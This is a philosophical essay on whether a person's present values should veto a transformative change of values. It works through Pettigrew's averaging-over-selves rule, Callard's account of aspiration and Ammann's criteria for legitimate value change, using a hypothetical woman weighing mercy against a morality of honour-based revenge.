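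Some predictions of gladness still deserve weight. The runner already wants to be fit and expects only to get over an evening's laziness. Likewise, if Ana expected to be glad because she would learn that feuds kill far fewer people than the courts at home, that discovery would matter by her present standards. She should give less weight to gladness that she could feel only after her standards had changed.

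### The solutions Pettigrew rejects

Before offering his own theory, Pettigrew considers three ways of avoiding the conflict between present and later values.

One could deny that our values really change, as Stigler and Becker did. Someone who most enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays values the pleasure of eating on both days. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because he was treating a change in what pleases him as a change in his values.

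Pettigrew accepts this account of ice cream and broccoli, but not of careers or children. The only thing people seem to value throughout such changes is getting whatever they value at the time. If Ana decided on that basis, she would reason like the hedonistic agent described earlier, and would convert no matter how much revenge horrifies her now. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would give it up whenever you could have values that are easier to satisfy.

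One could also appeal to the values a person wants to have. Pettigrew's character Giang cares only about serious things but wishes he were a little more frivolous, which seems a good reason for him to spend time with a frivolous friend. But such wishes often change along with the values they are about. Ana now wants to be merciful, but after the oath she would probably want to be honourable. Even when the wishes stay the same, Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies, since Giang could just as well resolve his conflict by ceasing to want to be frivolous.

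The remaining proposal is that our values are opinions about what is objectively valuable. If so, choosing between present and later values is like choosing between present and later beliefs, and we already know how to do that. We treat what we will later believe as evidence only if we expect to have learned something by then. If you have just eaten magic mushrooms and know that in ten minutes you will be sure you are floating in outer space, that gives you no reason to believe it now.

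Pettigrew thinks this could handle every case but requires far too many objective facts. There would have to be a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by exactly how much. That is hard to believe, but it is easier to believe there is a fact about whether Ana may kill her neighbour's cousin.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's own proposal builds on his view that a person is something like a collective of selves. In his Open for Debate post, he compares a decision about parenthood to casting a vote that gives weight to fellow citizens' interests as well as one's own. The present self has the power to decide for now, but will later pass it to future selves.

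The book turns this into a rule. Take a possible future and the selves who exist in it, from the person's past selves to her last. Each self gives that future a utility, U, and has a weight, α, and the weights add up to 1. The score of the future is then

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ.

If an option could lead to several futures, its value is its expected score, calculated using the present self's probabilities. So the rule averages the selves' values but not their beliefs.

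Pettigrew averages people's values rather than their verdicts, because people can agree on a verdict for opposite reasons. Suppose Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura assigns a utility of 3 to seeing a film about the president and −5 to seeing a political drama, and she is 75 per cent sure it is about the president. Noni's tastes and expectations are the reverse. Each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going and 0 from staying at home, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will get 3 and the other −5, for an average of −1. For the same reason, Pettigrew says that people should describe their options in enough detail to include everything that any of their selves cares about.

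To apply the rule to Ana, let w be the weight on her present values and 1 − w the weight on her later self's. The result also depends on which later self judges each option. If the honour-loving Ana judges both, keeping her values scores 8w + 2(1 − w) and converting scores 3w + 9(1 − w), so she should convert if w is less than 7/12. If each option is instead judged by the later self it would produce, keeping her values scores 8 whatever the weight, because the Ana who goes home stays merciful. Converting still scores 3w + 9(1 − w), so she should convert only if w is less than 1/6.

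| Weight on present values | Honour-loving self judges both: keep | Honour-loving self judges both: convert | Each self judges her own life: keep | Each self judges her own life: convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Pettigrew's rule is the one in the last two columns, because it scores each future using only the values of the selves who exist in it. His main example confirms this. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value police work at 10 and conservation at 1. Pettigrew ignores the 1 because Aneri never becomes a police officer in the future where she works in conservation. Under his rule, she should join the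 police if the weight on her present values is less than 5/7.

This seems right, because if Ana goes home, there will be no honour-loving Ana to regret it. So under Pettigrew's rule, her later self's values count much less in favour of joining the valley than we might have feared. With equal weights, she should go home, but if the honour-loving self judged both lives, she would have to convert.

But the 1/6 depends on converted Ana rating her life one point higher than merciful Ana would rate hers. Suppose an elder is deciding whether to move to Ana's city and become merciful. If he would rate staying honourable at 9, and his present self rates converting at 2 while his later self would rate it at 8, he should refuse whatever weight each self gets. A single point therefore determines whether a later self's rating can ever justify converting, and we have not yet established how to compare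 a point of mercy with a point of honour.

### Vetoes and heavy weights

If w is 1, only Ana's present values count. They can block a conversion whatever her later self would think, as a veto would. They can also require a conversion, for example if she wants strongly enough to be a different sort of person.

Pettigrew calls a present self with all the power a dictator, and objects that it would never let a person break free of her current values unless doing so served those values. This is a good objection if her values are narrow or cruel, but if they are good, it is less clear what she loses by keeping them.

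If present values get any weight below 1, a high enough rating from one's later self can outweigh them. Suppose Ana gives her present values a weight of 5/6. Converting then wins if her later self would rate her new life above 33, since 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 33 = 8. People who have joined fanatical movements sometimes describe their new lives as incomparably better than their old ones. If we take their enthusiasm at face value, it counts in favour of becoming a fanatic, and only giving present values a weight of 1 guarantees that it won't prevail.

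### Comparing one self's units with another's

As we saw at the start, multiplying every honour score by ten can change Ana's decision, even though the honour morality's ranking stays the same. Pettigrew's rule also depends on where each self's scale starts. Suppose we add 10 to every honour score, as we add 273 to convert Celsius to kelvins. If the honour-loving self judged both options, both scores would rise by 10 and the decision would stay the same. But under Pettigrew's rule she judges only the converted life, which now scores 3w + 19(1 − w), so Ana should convert whenever w is less than 11/16, rather than only when it is less than 1/6.

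Weighing present values against later ones requires a common scale with a fixed unit and a fixed zero. One suggestion is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining ever more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the new 0 on his scale and pushes other outcomes up, so a lemon ice cream counts as more valuable to him merely because he has thought of something worse.

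The economist John Harsanyi suggested that we imagine ourselves in each person's place, with that person's tastes, and ask which position we would prefer. But in the choices that trouble us most, we often can't imagine the later self well enough to do this.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences. Ana might judge that she would come to value life under the oath more, by as much as the difference she now sees between a life she scores 2 and one she scores 8. On her present scale, it would rise from 3 to 9. If she can also judge how far life at home would fall, the two judgements fix the unit and the zero of her later scale.

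He thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, and for Aneri it may be, since she can talk to police officers who remember what they used to want. Ana might find nobody in the valley who has converted from mercy to honour. Even a convert who remembered her old feelings might misjudge their strength, especially if she now thought of them as timidity. Ana also has to compare her present feelings with ones she does not yet have.

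### Where the weights come from

Even with a common scale, Ana has to choose w. Pettigrew thinks rationality places almost no limits on this choice. He denies that we must weight all our selves equally, partly because equal weights would often require us to adapt to whatever is around us. Suppose someone lives in an oppressive society and has one past, one present and one future self, each of whom would give her life there a 2. If she campaigns for reform, all three will give it a 4. If she learns to approve of the oppression, her past and present selves will still give it a 2, but her future self will give it a higher score. With equal weights, she should learn to approve if that score is above 8, a conclusion Pettigrew finds intolerable.

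He prefers to give more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Selves may be connected because they share values that bear on the decision, because they share memories and beliefs, or because one has benefited from another's sacrifices. On this view, a future Ana who has no mercy should have less say in Ana's decision than one who has only grown more patient.

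The proposal could also deal with fanatics, since a later self with more extreme values is further from the present one and so gets less weight. Pettigrew expects this lower weight to balance the higher score the later self gives, but it may not. If Ana's later self has weight v and gives her life a score of x, converting comes to 3 + v(x − 3), which beats the 8 for going home if v(x − 3) is more than 5. Suppose x is 33. If the later self's weight falls to 1/5, v(x − 3) is 6 and Ana should convert. If it falls to 1/10, v(x − 3) is 3 and she should go home. So the proposal protects her only if the weight falls fast enough as the later self's values become more extreme, and Pettigrew doesn't say how fast that should be.

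Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a different objection. In the published book, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, because his present values are closer to him. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to buying the portraits, even though her later values seem morally better.

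Burri points out that Pettigrew can allow for this by giving more weight to morally better values, since he never claimed that his list of considerations was complete. But she thinks it shows how little practical guidance the theory offers. The theory offers Ana hardly any, because she would have to know whether mercy or honour is better before she could give the better morality more weight. If she knew that, she would have much less need for an average.

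### Whether convictions can be averaged like tastes

Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs for reasons of fairness. Suppose you have to decide for a group. If you ask what everyone believes, treat their answers as evidence, and then go by your own conclusions, nobody can complain of unfair treatment, because everyone was trying to get at the same truth. But if you ask what everyone values and then go by your own values, the others can complain that you ignored theirs.

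Whether Ana should average mercy with honour therefore depends on whether her conviction about killing is more like a belief or more like a taste. If it is like a taste, her later self can reasonably ask for a share in the decision. If it is a belief about what is right, she should treat her later self's view as evidence about whether the belief is true.

Treating another person's opinion as evidence can change your confidence in ways that averaging your opinions can't. In a case that Pettigrew takes from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, ten people in a room judge a series of claims. Nine always agree and are always right, and the tenth, who could be anyone, including you, is wrong. When you reach a conclusion alone, you should be 90 per cent confident in it. If you ask one other person at random and she agrees, you should become certain, because two people who agree must both be in the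 majority. If she disagrees, you should drop to 50 per cent. Averaging your 90 per cent confidence with that of someone equally confident would leave you at 90 per cent.

If we treat the opinion of Ana's later self as evidence, we need to know how she formed it. Her opinion counts for a lot if she learned something about what we owe the dead, but for much less if she came to approve of revenge because everyone she loved approved of it, however many years she has held it.

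Pettigrew objected that treating values as beliefs requires too many objective facts. But he accepts some, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. Somebody could consistently think that there is a fact about revenge killing but none about whether Aneri should prefer conformity. Someone who thought this would average her tastes when choosing a career, but not her convictions when the elders asked her to take the oath.

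He also says that we might give no weight to later selves with impermissible values, such as a self who has come to value oppression. If Ana thinks a willingness to kill for honour is impermissible, she can set her later self's weight to 0, which sets w to 1 and restores the dictatorship. An elder who thinks mercy towards a murderer is impermissible can do the same. Each would then average only over moralities they could already tolerate, which would probably exclude a foreign one.

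Some convictions can't have a utility in the ordinary sense. Decision theorists measure how much you value an outcome by finding a gamble between your best and worst outcomes that you think is exactly as good. This method works for Ana if she would accept a small risk of having to kill in exchange for enough happiness. If she would accept no such risk, however small, for any amount of happiness, the method can't assign the killing a utility. If we scored the killing at minus infinity to represent her view, any positive weight on her present values would make the total minus infinity, giving those values a veto. If her later self felt the same way about leaving a brother unavenged, both options could come out infinitely bad.

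### Whether old values keep their authority after a change

Suppose Ana took the oath ten years ago. Someone has now murdered her husband's brother, and the household has chosen her to avenge him. She remembers that she used to prefer mercy to revenge, and she may wonder whether that preference should still count.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do now partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew considers an apparent counterexample, which Brandt credits to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his life and proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel he shouldn't send for one, which suggests his old values still have some authority.

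Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed, and that he still admires people who face death without comfort but terror is interfering with his ability to act on that. In the same way, someone who can't resist another chocolate may still care more about her health. If Ana's hand shakes as she loads the rifle, she might just be afraid, or she might find that she has never stopped valuing mercy. In the second case, mercy would be one of her present values, and its authority wouldn't depend on her past.

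How long a change lasts seems to matter too. As Pettigrew notes, we tend to side with a person's earlier preferences against a temptation that comes and goes with the situation, such as wanting to stay at a poker table. We are less inclined to when the new preferences last and come from a profound change in the person's life. If Ana wants revenge only on the night after a funeral, she has good reason to wait for her usual values to return. But if she has wanted to live by honour for ten years, it is hard to say that mercy is still her real view.

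In his Open for Debate post, Pettigrew suggests that we may owe our past selves consideration if they made sacrifices that put us where we are now. For example, the younger Ana may have worked for years to save the money that bought converted Ana's house. But converted Ana would owe her the same gratitude if she had been saving for a life of crime. The sacrifice gives converted Ana a reason to take her younger self's wishes into account, but not to think those wishes were right.

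Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman, first told in 1973, gives old values a stronger claim. A young socialist will one day inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise never to cancel it, even if he asks. In middle age, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it.

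Normally, someone you made a promise to can release you from it. Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel that her middle-aged husband can't do this, because she made the promise to the young man, who in an important sense is no longer there. If Parfit is right, values you have given up can still bind other people. Ana could arrange something similar by asking her sister at home to look after her savings and never to send money for rifles, whatever Ana writes from the valley.

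However, if the husband has become a different person, it is unclear why the young man was entitled to give away an estate that someone else would inherit. If he is still the same person, it is unclear why he can't release his wife from her promise. Parfit could reply that being the same person is a matter of degree. This is possible, but the connection between the young man and the husband would have to be strong enough for the young man to give away the land and too weak for the husband to cancel the promise.

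Our sympathy may also depend on the young man's ideals. Suppose he had been a harsh landlord who planned to evict the peasants, feared he would grow soft, and made his wife promise to hold him to the plan. Few of us would want her to keep that promise once he had grown kinder. If so, we sided with the young socialist at least partly because we thought he was right about the land.

The promise binds the wife, not the husband. Even if she is right to refuse him, he may have no reason to go back to socialism. Similarly, the sister who refuses to send money may be loyal to the Ana she knew, but the converted Ana still has to decide for herself whether to answer for the murder.

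Dementia raises the question of whether a person's former values should still count when she may no longer be able to consider them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia. He thought her doctors should respect it, because she had held convictions about what would make her life as a whole a good one and could no longer form new ones to replace them.

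Agnieszka Jaworska replied in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they have lost their sense of their lives as a whole. They may think some of their wishes matter more than others, and feel they have done wrong if they act against the ones that matter more. If so, they have present values for their carers to respect, and the case for following their former values is weaker.

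Dworkin's argument applies only to people who have lost the ability to compare their values. After her conversion, Ana can still compare mercy with honour, and she has chosen honour, so the argument gives her no reason to go back. If she later lost this ability, the argument would protect honour. For example, if she developed dementia and grew fond of a young man from the enemy household who visited her, her family would have to decide whether to send him away because she would once have wanted them to.

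## Working towards a value one does not yet hold

The discussion so far has treated Ana's change as a single decision, as if she would value mercy until she took the oath and honour from then on. But most people who come to value something new work at it for years, often before they can say what is good about it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard calls this work aspiration and asks how anyone can do it.

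### The paradox of self-creation

When you acquire a new value, either it follows from values you already had or it doesn't. If it follows, you have only worked out what your existing values implied. If it doesn't, it must have come from chance or other people, so you didn't bring about the change yourself. Callard adapts this paradox from Galen Strawson, who thinks that people can't create their own values and so can't be morally responsible for acting on them.

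Suppose Ana hates revenge but discovers that it is the only way to keep the peace in her valley, which she also wants. She could accept revenge or give up on peace. If she accepts revenge because she wants peace more than she hates revenge, she is following priorities she already had. If nothing in her favours either choice, she is choosing at random, and any improvement in her values would be luck.

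Callard argues that reflective endorsement doesn't help here. Ana can't fairly ask whether mercy is valuable, because she already values it. She could ask whether someone who valued only loyalty and courage ought to value mercy too, but she isn't that person, so the answer wouldn't tell her what to value. And if she concluded that consistency required her to value honour, she still wouldn't value it, just as people don't start enjoying exercise by deciding that they should.

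The paradox leaves room for one kind of deliberate change. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard describes visiting relatives in Hungary as a vegetarian. Everything they cooked for her contained meat, and she decided that refusing it made her a bad guest, so she set out to eat meat and to enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and could see in advance what she would gain.

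An absolute veto would let Ana take up music, since none of her values condemns it. But where her values already condemn something, such as revenge, the veto would limit her to self-cultivation. She could become more consistently merciful, or even give up some of her mercy if her other values required it, but she could not work towards a value that her present values, taken together, reject.

### The music student

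Callard responds to this problem by denying that a new value must get its support from the old ones. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student's interest might begin with a concert that affects her more than she expected. She senses that she is missing something in music, but she can't say what it is or how it would fit with the rest of her life.

During the class, the student finds symphonies hard work. She promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end, imagines making an entrance at a concert hall, and pinches herself to stay awake. She also wants a good grade. Another student wants only the grade and would happily take a shortcut to it, but the first student would refuse any shortcut that brought her no closer to loving music.

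Callard says that this student acts on a proleptic reason, which is a reason to pursue a value one only partly grasps so far. She is moved partly by something she can already appreciate, such as the grade or the thought of becoming cultured, and partly by the value of music itself, which she will see clearly only once she loves it. She is a little embarrassed that she needs the grade and hopes to stop needing it.

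At first the student relies on her teacher to tell her what to listen for, but she needs him less and less. Years later, she may say that this was what she had wanted all along, although she couldn't have described it when she started. Callard thinks that no one can fully justify what the student did until then.

People who love music don't pinch themselves to stay awake during a piece, so taken by itself, the student's pinching is a sign that she doesn't appreciate music. It makes sense as a response to music only because she is trying to become someone who can listen without pinching herself. Her present desires cause the pinching, so the future doesn't have to affect the past. But the appreciation she is working towards makes the pinching a good idea.

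Joseph Raz compared taking up a goal to making a promise that the later self then has reason to keep. Callard reverses this usual order of authority, since she thinks an aspirant's earlier self has to live up to the later one. If she is right, people can be guided by more than their present standards, contrary to the second premise of the argument for refusing. They also don't need to know what a new life is like before they start on it, which was the problem Paul raised.

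Callard agrees that nobody can step outside their own character to remake it. Philosophers often compare people to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. Callard points out that the sailors don't have to keep the same design, and could turn a rowing boat into a warship plank by plank.

### Ana's two points of view

The student who learns to love music gives up little except some free evenings. Callard also discusses people who have more to lose. Some adults without children value the freedom this gives them, and would lose it by becoming parents. Alcibiades, the ambitious young Athenian in Plato's *Symposium*, feels ashamed when he listens to Socrates, but living for honour is the only life he knows. Callard grants that such people may be right to think they would give up known goods for something that may not be good.

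Ana's case is even harder because her new value would contradict an old one. When the student yawns at a symphony, she treats the yawn as a fault in herself. At a vigil where people curse the other household, Ana would have to treat her horror the same way and make herself stay. If mercy is right, her horror is correct, and she would be training herself to ignore it.

Ana and the student also have different starting points. Like Scheffler, Callard thinks that valuing something involves both believing it is good and having feelings that match. The student believes that music is good but does not yet have the feelings. Ana already reacts strongly to insults but believes that revenge is wrong. Practice can teach people to enjoy things, but it is less clear that it can convince anyone that a killing is justified.

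Ana does have something to work from. She admires a man who risks his life for his dead brother, and she may always have felt that we owe the murdered something. This could be the near face of a proleptic reason. But if she can't yet see the far face, she can't be sure it is revenge. She might spend five years learning what the living owe the dead and conclude that they owe them an honest account of how they died.

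Callard would call Ana intrinsically conflicted. She told Richard Marshall in an interview that such a person sees the world from two ethical points of view, which are too far apart for the person to add up the reasons from both. Ana sees an insult as something to avenge from one point of view and something to forgive from the other. This may be why we couldn't find a common unit for mercy and honour.

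In Callard's view, deliberation can't settle the conflict because we deliberate from values that we hold fixed, and Ana is asking which values to hold. She has no third point of view from which to judge the other two. Callard thinks people resolve such conflicts gradually, by working their way into one point of view and out of the other.

But Ana could aspire to honour, or she could aspire to a deeper mercy and try to lose the anger she has picked up in the valley. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, notes that Callard admits she has not explained how people in conflict come to head one way rather than the other. He considers this gap much more serious than she does, and it matters for Ana because her question is mostly which value to aspire to.

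### Whether aspirants need a special kind of reason

Some reviewers doubt that there is any paradox to solve. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, describes how he learned to love running. He hated it at first, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. Running gradually became easier, and he discovered new things to enjoy, such as his control over his tiredness. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed.

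Katsafanas explains the music student in the same way. The student can't say much about why music is good, but she can say that people she respects love it and that she wants to understand why. People often know only roughly what they are doing. A man arguing with a friend may know that they are arguing about who is at fault, but not that he is also jealous.

He also sees nothing special in a reason with two faces. An athlete may want to win, but only against opponents who could beat him. This isn't just a desire to win plus a desire for difficulty, since he could satisfy the second by putting rocks in his socks. Yet we can understand the athlete's reason without a new theory.

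Wolfson thinks Callard creates the puzzle by granting that the student partly grasps the value of music and then treating her as if she didn't grasp it at all. He suggests that there are two kinds of student. One has heard something she liked and wants to hear more, and her interest in music fully explains why she takes the class. The other isn't drawn to music but is ashamed of not appreciating it, so she is mainly trying to improve herself. He thinks Alcibiades is like the second student, because Alcibiades is ashamed of his life but has no real desire for philosophy.

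Ana can use this distinction whether or not Wolfson is right about Callard. If she is drawn to what her neighbours see in loyalty to the dead, she may have begun to learn something. If she is only embarrassed to be the one adult at the table who would let an insult pass, she probably just wants the embarrassment to stop.

Callard argues against explaining aspiration one step at a time. If we say the student sat through an opera because she had promised herself a chocolate bar, and explain everything else she did the same way, her love of music becomes a side effect instead of something she was trying to achieve. The Ana who did her neighbours four favours did each for an ordinary reason, friendship, and ended up ready to kill without ever having tried to understand honour.

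Katsafanas and Wolfson could answer that an aspirant has one more ordinary desire, the desire to understand. That seems enough to distinguish her from someone who drifts. But they and Callard agree that people can reasonably start working towards a value before they can fully say what is good about it, and this point matters most for the veto.

### Reasons that present motives cannot reach

The disagreement has larger consequences for reasons internalism, the view that people have a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from their present motives could lead them to do it. Williams, its best-known defender, counted many kinds of thinking as such reasoning, including imagining how things would be. If internalism is true, the elders can't correctly tell Ana that she has a reason to take the oath unless the oath connects with something she already cares about.

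In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that internalism can't account for aspiration, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying values one already has. Wolfson discusses her example of Sue and Anne, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content, but Anne aspires to appreciate music more, so only Anne has a reason to take a class. Wolfson replies that Anne, unlike Sue, is dissatisfied, and that dissatisfaction is a present motive like any other.

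Callard told Marshall that an aspirant's dissatisfaction with her own motives is an attempt to acquire a desire, not just another desire. She compared the aspirant to an arrow in flight. She thinks that if we only list the arrow's position at each instant, we leave out its motion. Even if the comparison holds, an internalist could still say that Anne is already motivated to make the attempt, and that this motivation gives her a reason to take the class.

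If the internalist is right, Ana has a reason to explore honour only because she already cares about something in it, perhaps loyalty to the dead. Mercy then competes with another of her existing values. If Callard is right, Ana may have a reason to continue that she couldn't derive from anything she cares about now, and her existing values would have less authority to stop her.

But this would also help anyone who wanted to recruit her. A cult leader can always say that she will see the point once she has joined. An internalist can ask him what joining has to do with anything she cares about and, if he has no answer, reject his claim that she has a reason to join.

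*Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) connects Williams's internalism with his idea that we can imaginatively inhabit an outlook without endorsing it. This suggests it is fair to demand that the elders try to understand mercy as carefully as Ana has tried to understand honour before they tell her what she has reason to do.

### The aspiring gangster

Callard could answer the cult leader in another way, because she denies that people can become bad by aspiring. Aspiring is a way of learning what is valuable, and nobody can learn what isn't so. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that Callard thinks a supposedly aspiring gangster is merely ambitious. He wants power or wealth, and being a gangster has no further value for him to discover.

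Thomason worries that this makes the idea of a value too moral. Her example is the rock band Motörhead, whose singer said it would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The band could have worked hard at this, and there may be something good in it that is hard to put into words. Wolfson similarly asks why the gangsters' code of silence shouldn't count as a value, if a value is something people organise their lives around.

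Callard's description fits a gangster who wants money, but it doesn't fit Cohen's Mafioso, who keeps to his code even when he would rather not. A young recruit might work for years to feel bound by that code as older men do. Callard would have to say he is learning nothing, because the code contains nothing good to learn. She may be right, but we can't tell whether he is aspiring until we know whether the code is bad.

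Suppose that in the valley Ana is working towards honour and an elder's nephew towards mercy. They may be equally sincere and work equally hard. But if revenge is always wrong, only the nephew can be aspiring where killing is concerned, and if a brother does owe the dead man revenge, only Ana can be. Neither can tell which of them is aspiring by examining their own efforts.

Ana also can't rely on her later self's approval, because she can expect that approval whether or not she has learned anything. On Callard's view, a later self has authority because she understands a value better, so a later Ana who had merely been misled would have no authority.

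People's surroundings also affect how much we can blame them. According to Robert Hartman's review *Aspiration* (2019), Callard holds people responsible for their bad values to the extent that they culpably failed to aspire to better ones. Growing up without anyone to learn from can be an excuse. If mercy is right, an elder who never met a merciful person may be excused for not valuing it, but Ana would find it harder to excuse herself for unlearning it.

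### Telling progress from corruption

Callard says that aspirants can't confidently judge their own progress and have to rely on people who already hold the value. This works well enough for the student, who can ask her teacher whether she is hearing what there is to hear. If Ana asks the elders, they may tell her she is making progress whenever she pities an enemy less, while her sister at home would say she is getting worse.

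Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants always have someone to imitate. Ana has people to imitate on both sides, so she has to decide whom to trust. Her existing values will affect that decision. This is right if they have generally helped her to recognise good people and she doesn't trust only those who share her view of killing.

Thomason points out that it can also be hard to tell trying from pretending. Thomason and Callard agree that the two are different, though Callard allows that some pretending may help an aspirant. Someone who wants to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does, especially if everyone around her thinks she should like it. Ana depends on her neighbours for company and probably for firewood, so she has good reason to suspect herself of pretending.

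Ana could look at what has changed in her. A music student may stop fidgeting because she has begun to follow the music or because she has stopped listening. Similarly, if Ana no longer flinches when she hears of a killing, she can ask herself whether she has understood something new about what the killer's household had lost, or has learned nothing and just stopped thinking about the dead man's children.

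But noticing more doesn't prove progress either, because people can become very perceptive about the details of a cruel practice. The elders can distinguish a dozen kinds of insult, but that doesn't show that any insult deserves a killing.

### What remains of the veto

If Ana refuses to take any step towards honour until someone has fully justified honour to her, she may never take one, even if honour is worth having. The student would never have signed up for her class if she had required the same, and no elder who required it could learn mercy. Ana herself may have learned mercy by carrying soup to the deserters in her grandmother's attic, years before she could have said why they deserved mercy.

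However, Ana can still use mercy to judge each step. Listening to an elder explain a feud harms nobody, and she can leave a vigil. The student can drop her class if it doesn't help. But Ana couldn't take back a killing, and she might never gain the understanding that might have justified it.

Ana can also object to the oath because the elders want her to adopt their morality sincerely, and if Callard is right, people can't do this just by deciding to. She could truthfully promise to go on learning, but not to judge as the elders do. She could also stay in the valley and do her share of the work while refusing any part in a feud.

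As with the four favours, this protection may weaken as Ana becomes less merciful. She might be right to judge later steps more leniently, though, if she has learned something on the way. So she has good reason to be most careful about steps she couldn't reverse if she changed her mind.

An elder might tell Ana that nobody understands honour until he has killed for it. But most of the elder's neighbours have never killed anyone, and he presumably thinks they understand honour well enough. If he doesn't, he is asking Ana to kill a man before she can know whether it is right to do so.

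## Which ways of changing one's values are legitimate

Suppose an elder spends two winters patiently answering Ana's questions about revenge, leaves her free to go home whenever she likes, and gradually persuades her to accept a morality of honour. Suppose instead that her hosts hide her letters, wake her every night to curse the other household, and drug her tea. She might end up with the same morality either way, but most people would object to the second method whatever they thought of revenge. So perhaps Ana's existing values should have a veto over how she changes but not over which morality she adopts.

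An advantage of the proposal is that Ana and the elders might agree that nobody should drug a guest, even though they can't agree on which morality is right.

### Daniel and Elsa

People's values have to change. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations that their values don't yet cover. They may then add a value, or refine or replace an existing one. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down.

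To separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and in the end he loves the music as much as the friend who took him does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and she comes to love the music because the cult uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.

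Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, so our objection to what happened to Elsa can't be to jazz itself. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, borrowing the terms from political philosophy, where they describe the procedures of institutions. Ammann proposes that the main difference is self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped after any concert. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting with the cult, but its methods soon made further choices difficult.

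Ammann's third character, Finley, has no interest in jazz until a website starts recommending videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for anything either, and the company that chose the videos mostly wanted to make money. Ammann thinks this case shares features with both of the other cases. Ana's anger at insults is probably like Finley's obsession with jazz, since she picked it up from the people she spent time with and was free to leave.

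One reader objected that a change can be acceptable even if nobody can interrupt it. Sometimes you have to cross a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. Similarly, an alcoholic might ask a clinic to lock him in for a month and ignore his pleas to leave. The reader suggested that such a change is acceptable if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it if she knew much more. Ammann found this appealing, but doubted that there is a single better-informed version of a person, or that we could know what that version would accept. Galaxy Joe raised the same doubts.

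The alcoholic is a fairly easy case because he chose the clinic while he could still refuse. Ammann gives a harder one, a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war. The criterion forbids pressing it unless people could back out afterwards. Ammann accepts this loss, arguing that a world without any such restriction would risk much worse.

Forbidding changes to a person's values that they haven't agreed to and can't reverse may be a good policy for people with the power to make such changes, but it is less convincing as an absolute rule. Suppose somebody slips a cure for cruelty into Caligula's wine. He never agreed to it and can't reverse it, so the change is illegitimate under this rule, yet his next victim would have good reason to be glad of it. We could say that the cure wrongs Caligula and that somebody should give it to him anyway. But then the way a change came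 about is only one consideration, which the good it does can outweigh.

### Values a person did not resist

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a more exact condition, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticising it. Put simply, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she attended to how the desire was developing and did not resist it, or she would not have resisted it if she had attended;
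2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman wrote about desires, but in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, he conceded that this focus was too narrow. We can read his conditions as covering values as well.

These conditions go beyond Frankfurt's idea that a desire is yours if you are satisfied with it. Elsa is satisfied with her love of jazz, but it fails the first condition if she would have resisted the drugging had she noticed it. It fails the second if she noticed but did nothing because the drugs had dulled her.

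Mele's best-known example is about a different kind of change. Beth is one of the kindest people alive. One night, while she sleeps, manipulators replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, reflects on the desire, finds that it fits everything she cares about, and acts on it. Chuck has the same values, but he deliberately hardened himself until he stopped feeling guilty about his cruelty.

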